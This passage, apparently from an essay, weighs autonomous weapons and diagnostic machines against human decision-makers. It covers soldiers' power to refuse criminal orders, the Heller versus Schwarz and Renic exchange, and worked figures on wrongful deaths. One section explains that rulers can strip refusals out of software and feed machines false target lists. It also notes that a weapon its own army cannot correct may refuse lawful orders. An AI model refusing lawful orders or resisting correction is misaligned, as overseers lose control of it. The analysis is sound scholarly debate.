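Their argument also shows that the figures are incomplete. The 100 and the 60 include only wrongful deaths, so the death of Orwell's running man would not have been counted. If soldiers spared more than 40 lawful targets whom the machine would have killed, fewer people might die in total with humans in charge. Nobody knows how often soldiers spare such targets, or how many people the spared fighters later kill.

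### Refusing orders

Soldiers can also refuse to carry out a crime. In August 1991, coup leaders in Moscow wanted commandos from the KGB's Alpha Group to storm the Russian parliament building. The commandos refused, and the coup soon collapsed. A ruler who wants to attack his own citizens normally needs thousands of people to cooperate, and he cannot be sure that they will.

Soldiers' ability to refuse orders to kill is an unreliable protection. At My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, some American soldiers refused to shoot villagers, but others killed hundreds of them. Yet even occasional refusals can deter a ruler who doesn't know which units will obey. Simpson and Müller, who would permit some autonomous weapons, acknowledge that these weapons could weaken soldiers' power to stop an unjust war by refusing to fight in it.

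Engineers can build machines that refuse. Arkin's ethical governor stopped a simulated drone from attacking a funeral, and the companies that make language models train them to decline some requests. But a ruler who can change the software can remove the refusal from every copy at once, whereas he would have to persuade or replace soldiers one by one. He might also give the software false information, such as a list that labels protesters as armed rebels.

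Engineers could make the refusal harder to remove, for example by requiring a court and a legislature to approve any change. But a weapon that its own army cannot correct is also dangerous, because it may refuse a lawful order or keep making a mistake. Governments also have little incentive to buy such a weapon. Under the American memorandum of June 2026, which bars suppliers from disabling military AI without the government's approval, a company could not use its software to block an unlawful campaign.

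Having a human approve each target may not preserve the power to refuse criminal orders. An officer who sees only a name and a score may not know that the order is criminal. Refusal is a better check where people can see what an operation is for, such as when they plan it or launch the weapons. An army could require several people to agree at those points and let the machine make the faster decisions that follow.

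### Heller against Schwarz and Renic

Heller (2023) attacked many of these arguments for assuming a clear-sighted and self-controlled soldier who does not exist. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reply that they know of no critic who thinks people behave well in war. They argue that the laws of war were written for flawed people and assume that someone who understands killing will take responsibility for it.

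They also accuse Heller of comparing real soldiers with imaginary machines. He had cited a 95% figure for a weapon scanner, which they traced to a company's promotional video for a product meant for places such as shopping malls and hotels. They prefer to judge weapons by how armies use them. In one account of Maven, a person could approve 80 targets in an hour, which left little room for judgement.

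Replying in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) accepts that companies exaggerate. He would allow an autonomous weapon only where it follows the law at least as well as soldiers do, and the state that wants to use it would have to prove that it does. He thinks weapons could meet this standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in crowded cities. He says he will join the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots if machines never meet it.

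Heller also argues that soldiers can follow the law of war because most of it depends on what they can see, such as a white flag, rather than on what people intend. He expects machines to learn to read such signs more easily than armies can rid soldiers of fear, partly because no exercise can safely reproduce the fear of death. He concedes that some cases, such as two boys playing with toy guns, need human judgement.

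Schwarz and Renic are right that a vendor's video is poor evidence of what happens on a battlefield. But Heller's argument is about what follows if the machine is more accurate, so much of their reply doesn't apply to it. They still think it matters that a machine cannot understand a violent death, but they do not say how many additional deaths this would justify. Heller presses them on this point and considers it unethical to reject a weapon that would kill fewer civilians.

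Schwarz and Renic have a better argument from history. They warn that when armies have made killing systematic and anonymous, worse conduct has often followed. If autonomous weapons had the same effect, they could make a war more brutal as a whole even while making each attack more accurate. Heller would have to take this argument seriously by his own standards, because it is a prediction about consequences.

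### 100 deaths or 60

When a hospital is looking for disease, none of these reasons seems strong enough to justify the 40 deaths. The patients came for help, and the machine is used for their benefit. A doctor can still explain the result and listen to them, and a hospital director can still answer for the system. Someone who feels degraded by a machine's diagnosis can ask for a doctor's instead. If a tenth of 100,000 patients with similar risks choose the doctor, about four more people will die than if everyone used the machine, and they will have chosen that risk.

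A lower total could still be unfair to some patients. Simpson and Müller discuss a policy that would cut expected deaths from 40 to 11 in a population of 20 million, but only by making one million of those people five times as likely to die. They think it is wrong to sacrifice some people's safety in this way when another policy would make everyone safer. The same thing could happen in the hospital, as in this invented example:

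| Patients | Deaths with a required human | Deaths with the machine alone |
|---|---|---|
| 90,000 with the common form of a disease | 90 | 36 |
| 10,000 with the rare form | 10 | 24 |
| All 100,000 | 100 | 60 |

Patients with the rare form have good reason to object, because their risk more than doubles. If the hospital can identify them beforehand, it should keep the human for them, which would reduce the total to 46 deaths. If nobody can tell who has which form, each patient's risk falls from 0.1% to 0.06%, and everyone has a reason to accept the machine.

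War differs from medicine partly because civilians have not agreed to any of the risk. Even if villagers said they would rather face accurate robots than badly trained soldiers, Sparrow thinks this would hardly count as consent, since the army threatens them either way. He also argues that an army owes innocent people perfect protection, so killing fewer of them than someone else would is no excuse. This is a good reason not to call the 60 deaths acceptable, but it is not a reason to prefer an army that kills 100. If neither army can protect civilians adequately, perhaps the attack should not take place.

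The number of attacks may also rise. Sparrow warns that a government may fight more often when its own soldiers are safe, whereas a hospital does not get more cancer patients because its software is good. Suppose the 100 and the 60 wrongful deaths each come from 1,000 attacks. If the machine makes attacks so quick and cheap that the army carries out 2,000, it will kill 120 people wrongfully. Its advantage disappears at about 1,670 attacks, when it wrongfully kills 100.

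Soldiers' power to refuse orders could justify the 40 deaths in war for a similar reason. Suppose their refusals sometimes prevent a massacre of 10,000 people. Requiring humans would save lives overall if it lowered the chance of such a massacre by more than 0.4 percentage points. Nobody can estimate that chance well, and it would vary greatly between a democracy with independent courts and a dictatorship. Letting a ship's gun shoot down incoming missiles on its own removes very little of this protection, but replacing a country's infantry and police with machines removes most of it.
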